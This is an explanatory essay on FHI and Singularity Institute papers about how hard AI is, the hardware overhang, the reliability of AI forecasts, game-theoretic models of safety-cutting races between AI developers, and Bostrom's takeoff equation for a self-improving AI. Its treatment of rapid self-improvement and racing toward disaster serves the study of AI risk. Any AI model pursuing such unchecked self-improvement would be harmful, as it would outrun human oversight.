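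## What did the joint papers say about how hard AI is and how fast it would spread?

Bostrom's work on observers also bears on whether engineers can build human-level AI. He and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute wrote about this connection in a 2012 article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In 2010, Shulman and Anders Sandberg had written a short conference paper about what might happen soon after somebody built human-level AI. Both papers had one author from each institute, and each examined a popular argument for expecting human-level AI within decades.

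### The argument from evolution

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguished two versions of the argument that because evolution produced human intelligence without planning, engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been making this argument since the 1970s. He compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people flew.

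The general version of the argument from evolution is that evolution's success shows workable designs for intelligence are not extremely rare, so engineers will probably find one before long. This needs some independent reason to think that engineers search well. There is some evidence that they do. In his talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things easier for people than for evolution. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need the argument from evolution at all.

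In the other version, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. There are about 10^19 insects in the world, and if each has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, together they have 10^24 neurons. They multiplied this by ten to cover other animals. Replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would then take 10^34 times as much computing power as simulating one neuron in real time. They put the total at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOPS (calculations per second), depending on the level of detail. The inputs they list give a lower end of about 10^34, which strengthens their conclusion.

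The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS. If computers became ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, as they recently had, it would take about 100 years to reach even 10^31 FLOPS and almost 190 to reach 10^44. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computing power needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good way to narrow the range. They doubted that the reduction would be large enough, so the case for AI had to rest mainly on the general version of the argument.

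### What if we were just lucky?

Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. But even if it evolved on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone able to ask how hard it was would live on one of those planets. So it seems we can't infer anything about the odds from the fact that intelligence evolved here.

Sonar is different, because people could have evolved on a planet without it. If sonar were very rare, we probably wouldn't find it on ours, so its presence in bats and dolphins is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve.

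Whether our own existence is evidence depends on whether we adopt the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which concerns the proportion of observers in our situation, or the self-indication assumption (SIA), which also favours worlds with more such observers. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You know this, and then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

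| | Chance of heads before you learn your room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

For example, two theories might seem equally likely at first: that intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 planets with life, or on 1 in a million. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the theories stay equally likely, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, the first theory becomes 100,000 times as likely as the second, because it implies 100,000 times as many observers.

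With odds of 1 in 10^1000, SIA's effect is so large that almost no evidence could outweigh it. Even if biological evidence made it look a trillion trillion times as likely that intelligence was hard to evolve as that it was easy, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was easy. This is the presumptuous philosopher problem again, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will object to settling a question about biology this way.

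SIA doesn't always favour the easiest possible evolution, though, because if intelligence usually arose early, fewer observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. We also see no aliens, so something must stop life from spreading visibly through space. SIA favours explanations in which this obstacle comes after intelligence evolves, since they allow more observers like us. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that this counts against very powerful AI, because such AI should be good at overcoming obstacles to space travel. Shulman and Bostrom thought her point might be irrelevant, because SIA also makes it much more likely that we live in a computer simulation. That would favour AI, which would make it easier to run simulations with huge populations. I think this chain of consequences gives us more reason to distrust SIA here than to expect AI.

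### Octopuses and locks

Under SSA, the details of Earth's history are evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved once here, but not that anything like it evolved twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately. So evolving a fairly intelligent animal from one with a very simple nervous system is probably not extremely hard.

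This evidence doesn't show how hard it was for neurons to evolve, or for animal intelligence to reach the human level. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, which may have evolved them by luck. No other species on Earth has reached the human level, which may mean that the last stretch is very hard, or only that the first species to complete it takes over the role and prevents others from following. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that doesn't scale up, much as a chess program can't easily be adapted to do anything else.

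The timing of evolution is another clue. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on a planet that will be habitable for roughly 5.5 billion. If it usually took far less time, we would expect to have evolved earlier. It would be a coincidence if the usual time were about as long as a planet stays habitable, so Carter concluded that the usual time is probably much longer and that intelligence is rare.

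But the same dates also limit how many unlikely steps there were. Robin Hanson explained this with the example of a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. In the attempts that succeed, even a lock that would normally take a million years will have taken perhaps 0.2 or 0.3 hours, about the same as a lock that normally takes ten hours. The time left over at the end is usually about as long as the time between picking one hard lock and the next.

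In evolution, a "hard step" is one that would normally take longer than the planet has. The chance of completing *n* such steps in time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. If Earth has 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion years left, the share of planets with intelligent life on which it arose at least this early is

(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

| Hard steps | Share of such planets that finish this early |
| --- | --- |
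| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 5 billion |

So there were probably few hard steps, and almost certainly not hundreds. If there were seven, they would be about 700 million years apart on average, so it is very unlikely that two of them fell within the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. This suggests that AI may be easier to build, since engineers already have computers and don't need to reinvent cells.

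The formula limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, which weakens the argument. A single step with odds of 1 in 10^1000 would fit the dates. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that, under SSA, the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. They claim only to have ruled out many of the ways it could have been hard, which should make AI seem somewhat more feasible.

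The draft abstract, reproduced in a LessWrong post also called *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made a stronger claim than the printed one. It said that a probabilistic version of the argument "emerges largely intact". The printed abstract says that the objection can be "wholly or moderately defused", depending on disputed questions about observers, and that other challenges remain. This is closer to what the article shows.

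Readers on LessWrong made some good criticisms. One reader found it odd to discuss evolving intelligence on a computer without looking at how well existing genetic algorithms worked, and the article still has little on this. Another objected that Carter's model leaves out mass extinctions, which can undo a hard step. According to a long footnote in the printed version, the model may therefore underestimate the number of hard steps, but the effect is small at plausible rates of catastrophe.

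### Why a late breakthrough could be sudden

In a 2010 paper presented in Munich that October, Shulman and Sandberg assumed that human-level AI is possible and considered what follows if software is the difficult part. The paper opens with a popular argument that computers as powerful as a brain will be cheap within a few decades, that the software will follow within about two more decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Moravec had expected cheap machines to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Bostrom had used similar estimates in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) to argue for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033.

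*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes other people's reasoning behind the 2060 prediction. The online profile *Carl Shulman*, by Fabiano and ignoranceprior, mistakenly gives that prediction as the paper's own conclusion.

The day after the talk, Sandberg (2010) summarised its argument in *Why early singularities are softer*. Good hardware seemed unlikely to lead quickly to good software, because computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Sandberg suggested that progress depends on rare insights that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for a year probably can't match a thousand working for ten years, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last.

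If that is right, hardware may keep getting cheaper for decades while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, there will be far more computing power than one human-level AI needs. Sandberg called this surplus a *hardware overhang*.

For example, suppose one human-level AI needs 10^18 FLOPS, which Grace (2015) gives as Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for emulating a brain at the level of spiking neurons. Suppose also that a project can first afford this much computing power in 2030, and that the amount its budget buys then grows tenfold every 6.7 years.

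| Software ready in | Copies the project can run at once |
| --- | --- |
| 2030 | 1 |
| 2037 | about 10 |
| 2043 | about 100 |
| 2050 | about 1,000 |

If the software arrives in 2050, the project can start 1,000 copies at once, or run ten copies at 100 times human speed, each doing a century of thinking in a year. Unless the AI speeds things up, a project that succeeds in 2030 will also have 1,000 copies by 2050, but people will have had twenty years to study the AI while there were only a few copies.

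Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual intelligence explosion, while pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. A sharp explosion would be more dangerous because it would leave little time to make the AI safe and create a strong incentive to cut corners to get ahead. He suggested building institutions in advance and perhaps even slowing down hardware progress, though he doubted anyone would want to slow it. Another option was to speed up brain emulation, in the hope of reaching human-level machines before the overhang grew. But emulation could be delayed by problems in neuroscience and produce an overhang of its own.

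### What the conclusion depends on

The argument depends on at least four assumptions. Hardware has to keep improving while progress on the software stalls. The missing software then has to arrive nearly all at once. Creating the AI can't take much more computing power than running it, or the early project would also have plenty to spare. Finally, running more copies of the AI, or running it faster, has to make research much faster.

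The last of these fits badly with Sandberg's reason for expecting software to develop slowly. If 10,000 human researchers can't do much in a year, it isn't obvious why 1,000 artificial ones could. Running them faster helps more than adding more of them, since a fast mind can develop ideas one after another, but it still has to wait for experiments. I think the overhang argument is sound about how many AIs there would be, but less convincing about how quickly they would improve themselves.

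Later work on computing bottlenecks makes this doubt more precise. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models software research as combining researchers and computing power. If neither can readily replace the other, adding AI researchers eventually stops helping, and an explosion through software alone requires software's growth rate to rise even when research effort stays constant. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a version in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, which would still fit a year's progress into about 12 days.

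The first assumption is doubtful too. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out that better hardware lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. The longer hardware keeps improving, the less likely software is to stay stuck, which makes a very large overhang less likely.

The idea still appeared in the January 2011 abstract that Salamon wrote with Bostrom for *Singularity Hypotheses*, and again in Muehlhauser and Bostrom's article on Friendly AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds the danger that very cheap hardware could let small teams build a superintelligence. It suggests that large, well-funded teams might therefore spend heavily on hardware early, so that one of them succeeds first, but also that this could leave less time for safety research.

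### How have the papers held up?

AI developers did roughly what that last proposal describes, for commercial reasons. In 2023 Shulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that spending on computers to train large models had recently doubled about every six months, while hardware took about two years to double in efficiency. This is nearly the opposite of unused hardware piling up over a long wait. It also counts against the claim that hardware does little for AI, because much of the progress came from training bigger models on more computers. Shulman said that some apparent software progress was possible only because researchers had so much computing power.

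But the prediction of many copies still holds, for a different reason. Training a modern AI takes far more computing power than running it. If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten, the same chips can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends. The early project in the 2010 argument would have had almost no spare computing power. In the interview, Shulman imagined AI as efficient as people running on the tens of millions of advanced chips that factories produce each year. He estimated that this would be like going from tens of thousands of AI researchers to hundreds of millions.

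He no longer thought human-level AI would arrive at a single moment. He said an intelligence explosion "has to start with something weaker than that", because AI would greatly speed up research before it could match people at everything. AI has improved through a long series of public releases, which has given people more warning than the late, sudden breakthrough that worried Sandberg would have given.

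Cheap chips may not be enough for rapid growth either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the power, cooling and data centres that AI needs, all of which take time to build. In the model, these never limit AI if there is plenty of spare capacity, but too little delays both human-level AI and superintelligence.

Engineers have now built systems that can program and do advanced mathematics, and they did it without replaying evolution. That supports the general version of the evolutionary argument but also makes the argument less necessary, since people can now judge the difficulty of AI from AI itself. Shulman told Patel that the worry that Earth was a lucky planet was "not that important an issue", partly because engineers can skip steps such as forming cells. He also cited research by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel suggesting that the human brain is largely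 a scaled-up primate brain. If so, there may have been no hard step between apes and people. The evidence from octopuses and crows had left that question open, among others.

### Whose ideas were they?

Shulman and Bostrom don't seem to have said publicly who did what on the 2012 article, but much of it probably came from Shulman. His slides, which name only him and the Singularity Institute, already contain the comparison with sonar, the limit of about seven hard steps, the examples of clever animals and the contrast between SSA and SIA. However, the slides are undated, so he may have made them after he and Bostrom began working together.

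Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* supplied much of the theory. The slides quote his definition of SSA, and the article says its discussion of Carter draws on the book. The estimate of the computing needed to replay evolution isn't in the slides. It uses figures for simulating neurons from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report on brain emulation, so Bostrom may have contributed it, but Shulman could easily have taken the figures from the report himself.

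It is harder to tell what Shulman and Sandberg each contributed to the 2010 paper. Shulman had been writing about sudden change since at least 22 November 2008, when, according to Timelines Wiki, he published "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" on Overcoming Bias. The emphasis on software was also the Singularity Institute's view. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) called AI "primarily a software problem that will require new insight". Sandberg knew the hardware estimates from his work on emulation and probably contributed the idea of using emulation to get ahead of the overhang, but this is a guess, because Shulman had also written about emulation.

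## What did the joint work say about predicting AI and racing to build it?

Shulman's joint papers dealt with arguments for expecting human-level AI soon, while Armstrong at FHI and Sotala at the Singularity Institute examined whether there was any reason to trust the people who had predicted when it would arrive. A year later, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out what might happen if several teams competed to build it.

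### Ninety-five dates for AI

Two researchers for the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the year given a 50% probability if there was one. He also presented the results at the 2012 Summit.

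Armstrong and Sotala expected predictions of when human-level AI would arrive to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting human-level AI could get that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which needs only work and money, from "insight", which needs new ideas. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, seldom tried to say when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open. Many forecasters assumed that AI would follow once computers were fast enough, without showing that it required no new insight.

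The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about how people arrive at such dates. One, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions (22%) fell within five years of it. The forecasting project AI Impacts later cleaned up the data, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017).

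The other theory is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their careers. The predictions fit this theory better, and 34 of the 95 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster among experts weak evidence of a preference for such dates, and some of the cluster may come from Armstrong's method. He had to decide whether a phrase like "within forty years" gave a range or an end date. If he read it as a range, its midpoint would be twenty years away, in the middle of the cluster.

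### The misread column

The paper claimed that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive. It reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, and that the two sets of dates looked almost identical overall.

Katja Grace, who had used the same data in her own forecasting work, noticed that the public spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. It had a column for how each person had made their prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight options. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, concluded that someone had misread this as a list of experts. The entry appeared 62 times, exactly the number of experts in the paper. AI researchers who used a model had therefore been counted as non-experts, and outsiders who relied on experts' opinions as experts. Rodney Brooks, Ray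 Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were each in both groups.

Armstrong responded with new figures for four groups of people:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Predictions by AGI researchers and other AI researchers differ, but both groups are small. AI Impacts' version of the data has only 13 predictions by AGI researchers since 2000, and 16 by other AI researchers. The difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

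Sotala accepted the correction in a post with the same title as Grace's, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He explained that the false conclusion came from a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant. He was embarrassed, but pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data. He also argued that there were still three reasons for their general distrust of experts' predicted dates: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and AI forecasting lacks the conditions in which people develop expertise.

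These three points hold up, as do the findings on age and, subject to the doubts about method, on the cluster. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker. Armstrong and Sotala found an "uncanny similarity" between the waiting times in 15 predictions that had already failed and those in the rest. But a prediction made in 1970 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed ones were bound to be fairly short-term. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also notes that comparing failed predictions with all predictions isn't the same as comparing old ones with new ones.

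By 2016 the false claim had already appeared in a second joint paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which again reported no evidence that experts' predictions differed from other people's. But most of the paper is about five famous cases that don't depend on the spreadsheet. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who were as well qualified as anyone, thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the field's optimism would fade. These cases show that experts can be wrong and an outsider right, but a few famous cases can't show how often that happens.

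### Forecasts in 2026

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, experienced forecasters and the public about AI, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, the survey defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, 24 years after the survey, which is still within the cluster that Armstrong and Sotala described.

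Experts have done better on shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The public and the "superforecasters", who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it a little. Armstrong and Sotala's argument about feedback would suggest this result, since AI researchers now see new results all the time. It is also evidence against the claim that expertise adds nothing, at least for forecasts of a year or two.

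### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how much safety competing teams would give up to build AI first, setting aside the question of when it would arrive. They assumed that the first true AI would be extremely powerful and might be disastrous if its makers skimped on safety, citing Omohundro and Yudkowsky, among others, on the danger.

Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

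A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much skill matters. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 4, a strong team can be so far ahead that a weak one can't catch up by doing so. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions can beat any team that takes full precautions.

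### Two teams that can see each other

Suppose there are two teams and both know both capabilities. The stronger team leads by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the weaker team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its AI would then work with about that probability. If it accepts defeat instead, it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. It therefore prefers to overtake whenever

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which means *s* > Δ / *e*

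If Δ is less than *e*, the stronger team chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, because it would lose the race if it were any safer. The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ / *e*. If Δ is at least *e*, the team chooses total safety. The result is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The chance falls to 60% if the enmity is 0.5, and to zero if it is 0.2. Two exactly equal teams with any enmity between them take no precautions.

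Small leads are more likely than large ones, because a lead of Δ has a probability density of 2(μ − Δ) / μ². Averaging the danger over all possible leads gives

Risk = *e* / μ − *e*² / (3μ²) if μ ≥ *e*

Risk = 1 − μ / (3*e*) if μ < *e*

For example, if μ is 2 and the enmity is 1, the risk is 1/2 − 1/12, or about 42%.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. They thought real AI developers were close to knowing nobody's, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. With two teams and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

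| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Suppose μ is 4, and the teams' capabilities are 3.5 and 3.4. If each team knows only its own capability, both think they are probably well ahead and take full precautions. If they can see each other's capabilities, the stronger team sees that its lead is only 0.1 and cuts its safety to 0.1, which makes the chance of disaster 90%.

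Teams that know nothing have even less reason to take risks. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises only to about 52.5%, and if it wins, its AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The team's expected utility falls from 0.5 to about 0.47.

Armstrong and colleagues called this an *information hazard*, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true information. Their abstract overstates their results by saying that the danger rises the more teams know. A race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about capabilities, but it can be safer when they know both their own and their rival's than when they know only their own. If μ and the enmity are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know both. In such a race, a team with low capability takes big risks if it doesn't know its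 rival's capability, but may take smaller ones if it learns that it is far ahead.

### More teams and more enmity

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With μ at 2 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% if every team's capability is public, and from 0% to 60% if no team knows any team's capability, even its own. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. At μ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

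Less enmity always reduces the danger. For two teams with public capabilities and μ at 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They acknowledged that this conflicted with their result about information, since teams that keep their capabilities secret will find it harder to trust each other.

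The model's results are quite sensitive to enmity. The high risk figures apply to teams that mind losing almost as much as they mind a disaster. If a disaster meant human extinction, most developers would presumably much rather see a rival succeed, and with an enmity of 0.1 the risk in the same race is only about 5%. Real teams might also race because they don't believe in the danger, but the model excludes this by assuming that every team knows exactly how risky its choices are. It also assumes that full precautions remove the danger completely, which may be impossible.

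### What if luck matters?

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead decides everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this. In their version, a team that leads by *d* after subtracting safety wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6, and near certainty if it is 100. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

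When a lead is less decisive, teams gain less by cutting corners, so the race is generally safer. The effect is strongest for closely matched teams that know each other's capabilities, which is the most dangerous case in the original model. If luck matters enough, the race is safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, even between bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues still found that the race is safest when teams don't even know their own capability. They also found that it is more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each team then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

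They used the Cold War to illustrate the effects of information. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. American officials believed they were behind and built missiles quickly, but by 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The Americans learned from Sputnik's launch that they really were slightly behind in space, and they launched their own satellite four months later. Both cases fit the idea that what countries know about each other affects how hard they compete, but the cases are weaker evidence about safety because they mostly show countries speeding up.

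*Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it finds that a bigger lead reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. In the 2013 model, a bigger lead never increases the risk, because a team that is far behind can't win by taking risks.

The finding about extra competitors has held up better. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model an industry with a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a disaster more likely once AGI arrives. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

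### What if teams can respond to each other?

The teams in the 2013 model choose once, at the same time, so none of them can slow down and wait to see whether the others follow. Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow this, and in them information looks much more useful.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing a technology until they decide to stop for good. Going further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from getting further ahead, both stop in time to limit the risk, because each knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out very slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. But finding out faster doesn't always help, because firms that trust each other only moderately may then each wait for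 the other to stop first.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. If they can hide their newest systems before releasing them, mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. This is compatible with the 2013 result, which assumes that competitors see each other's capability once, just before a final choice. But AI companies watch each other for years, so the newer game-theory models are probably a better guide to whether companies should be open about their progress.

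Openness can still have a downside. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) considers a laboratory that warns the public about a dangerous capability. The warning helps people defend themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may speed up. Ding's opening example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased AI model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. In Ding's model, laboratories with the most to lose from a faster rival stay silent more often. But if a laboratory gains only a lower risk of accident from giving a warning, the warnings it chooses to give reduce that risk overall, even after accounting for the rival's response.

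All these models assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how 338 people behaved in a simple race. In each round, players moved one step by choosing "Safe" or one and a half by choosing "Unsafe", which also paid more but increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to their choices. Players were more likely to choose "Unsafe" if their opponent had just done so, and there was weaker evidence that they were more likely to choose it when they were behind. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a team that knows it is far behind has little reason to cut corners. But players who were behind in the experiment had no reason to hold back to let a careful leader win, because a setback hurt only the player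 who had taken the risks.

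## What did Bostrom's Superintelligence owe to the Singularity Institute?

Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), published by Oxford University Press, includes a short version of the race model and other work he had done with people from the Singularity Institute. The institute's staff also commented on his drafts. His clearest debt to Yudkowsky is in the chapter on what goals a superintelligence should have. Yudkowsky was also working on how fast a superintelligence might develop, but Bostrom's chapter on that question takes a different approach.

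### From one chapter to a book

*Superintelligence* grew out of the AI chapter of a book on existential risk that Bostrom had begun in 2009. According to Sandberg, a study group at FHI discussed the work in progress, which led to several research papers. People at the January 2011 conference received a draft more than three years before the book was published.

In its review of its 2013 research, MIRI reported giving "100+ hours of feedback" on drafts of *Superintelligence* that year, compared with about 15 hours on Hanson's forthcoming book on brain emulation. A hundred hours is roughly two and a half weeks of full-time work for one person, or as much time as MIRI spent on two to ten of its in-depth blog posts. That is a lot of help with someone else's book, but little compared with the five years Bostrom spent on it. The figure doesn't show what he changed as a result.

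The acknowledgements are better evidence, because they come from Bostrom, who received the help. He thanks 60 people for extensive discussions. At least six had held a position at the Singularity Institute or MIRI: Yudkowsky, Shulman, Salamon, Grace, Fallenstein and Dewey. He thanks eleven people for "especially detailed comments", including Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, as well as Shulman and Dewey. He adds that the influences on the book were too many to document fully.

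Shulman contributed more than comments. At least three parts of *Superintelligence* deal with subjects on which he, a Singularity Institute researcher, had written papers with Bostrom. One box covers the computing power needed to replay evolution, and another covers the race between AI projects. A table gives the possible IQ gains from choosing embryos for higher intelligence, the subject of a paper that MIRI listed among its own research for 2013.

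MIRI planned to promote the book and publish a reading guide, hoping to interest more researchers in AI strategy. The weekly online *Superintelligence Reading Group* followed that guide, but it discussed the book after publication, so it can't have influenced the text. In *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky later described Bostrom's book as the original book-length introduction to AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals.

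### Bostrom's growth equation

Bostrom used *takeoff* for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow one improbable, and used a simple equation to explain why:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Recalcitrance can change along the way, as it does in a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last few pieces are easy again because few places are left to put them.

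The effort comes from the AI itself, the team building it and the rest of the world. At first the AI contributes very little. At what Bostrom calls the *crossover*, it starts to contribute more than everyone else combined. After that, making the AI more intelligent also substantially increases the effort going into its next improvement.

Suppose first that recalcitrance stays constant at *k*, and that the AI does all the work and applies all its intelligence *I* to improving itself. Then

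d*I*/d*t* = *I* / *k*, which gives *I* = *A* × e^(*t*/*k*)

where *A* is its intelligence at the start. This is exponential growth. If *k* is 26 months, the AI's intelligence doubles every 18 months for as long as these conditions last.

Now suppose that before the AI can help, a constant outside effort *c* doubles its intelligence every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as much as the one before for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/*I*. Once the AI adds its own effort to the team's, the equation becomes

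d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

At the crossover *I* equals *c*, so the total effort is already twice what it was.

| Growth since the crossover | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 18 months | 7.5 months |
| 4 times | 36 months | 12.2 months |
| 8 times | 54 months | 14.9 months |
| 1,000 times | about 15 years | just under 18 months |

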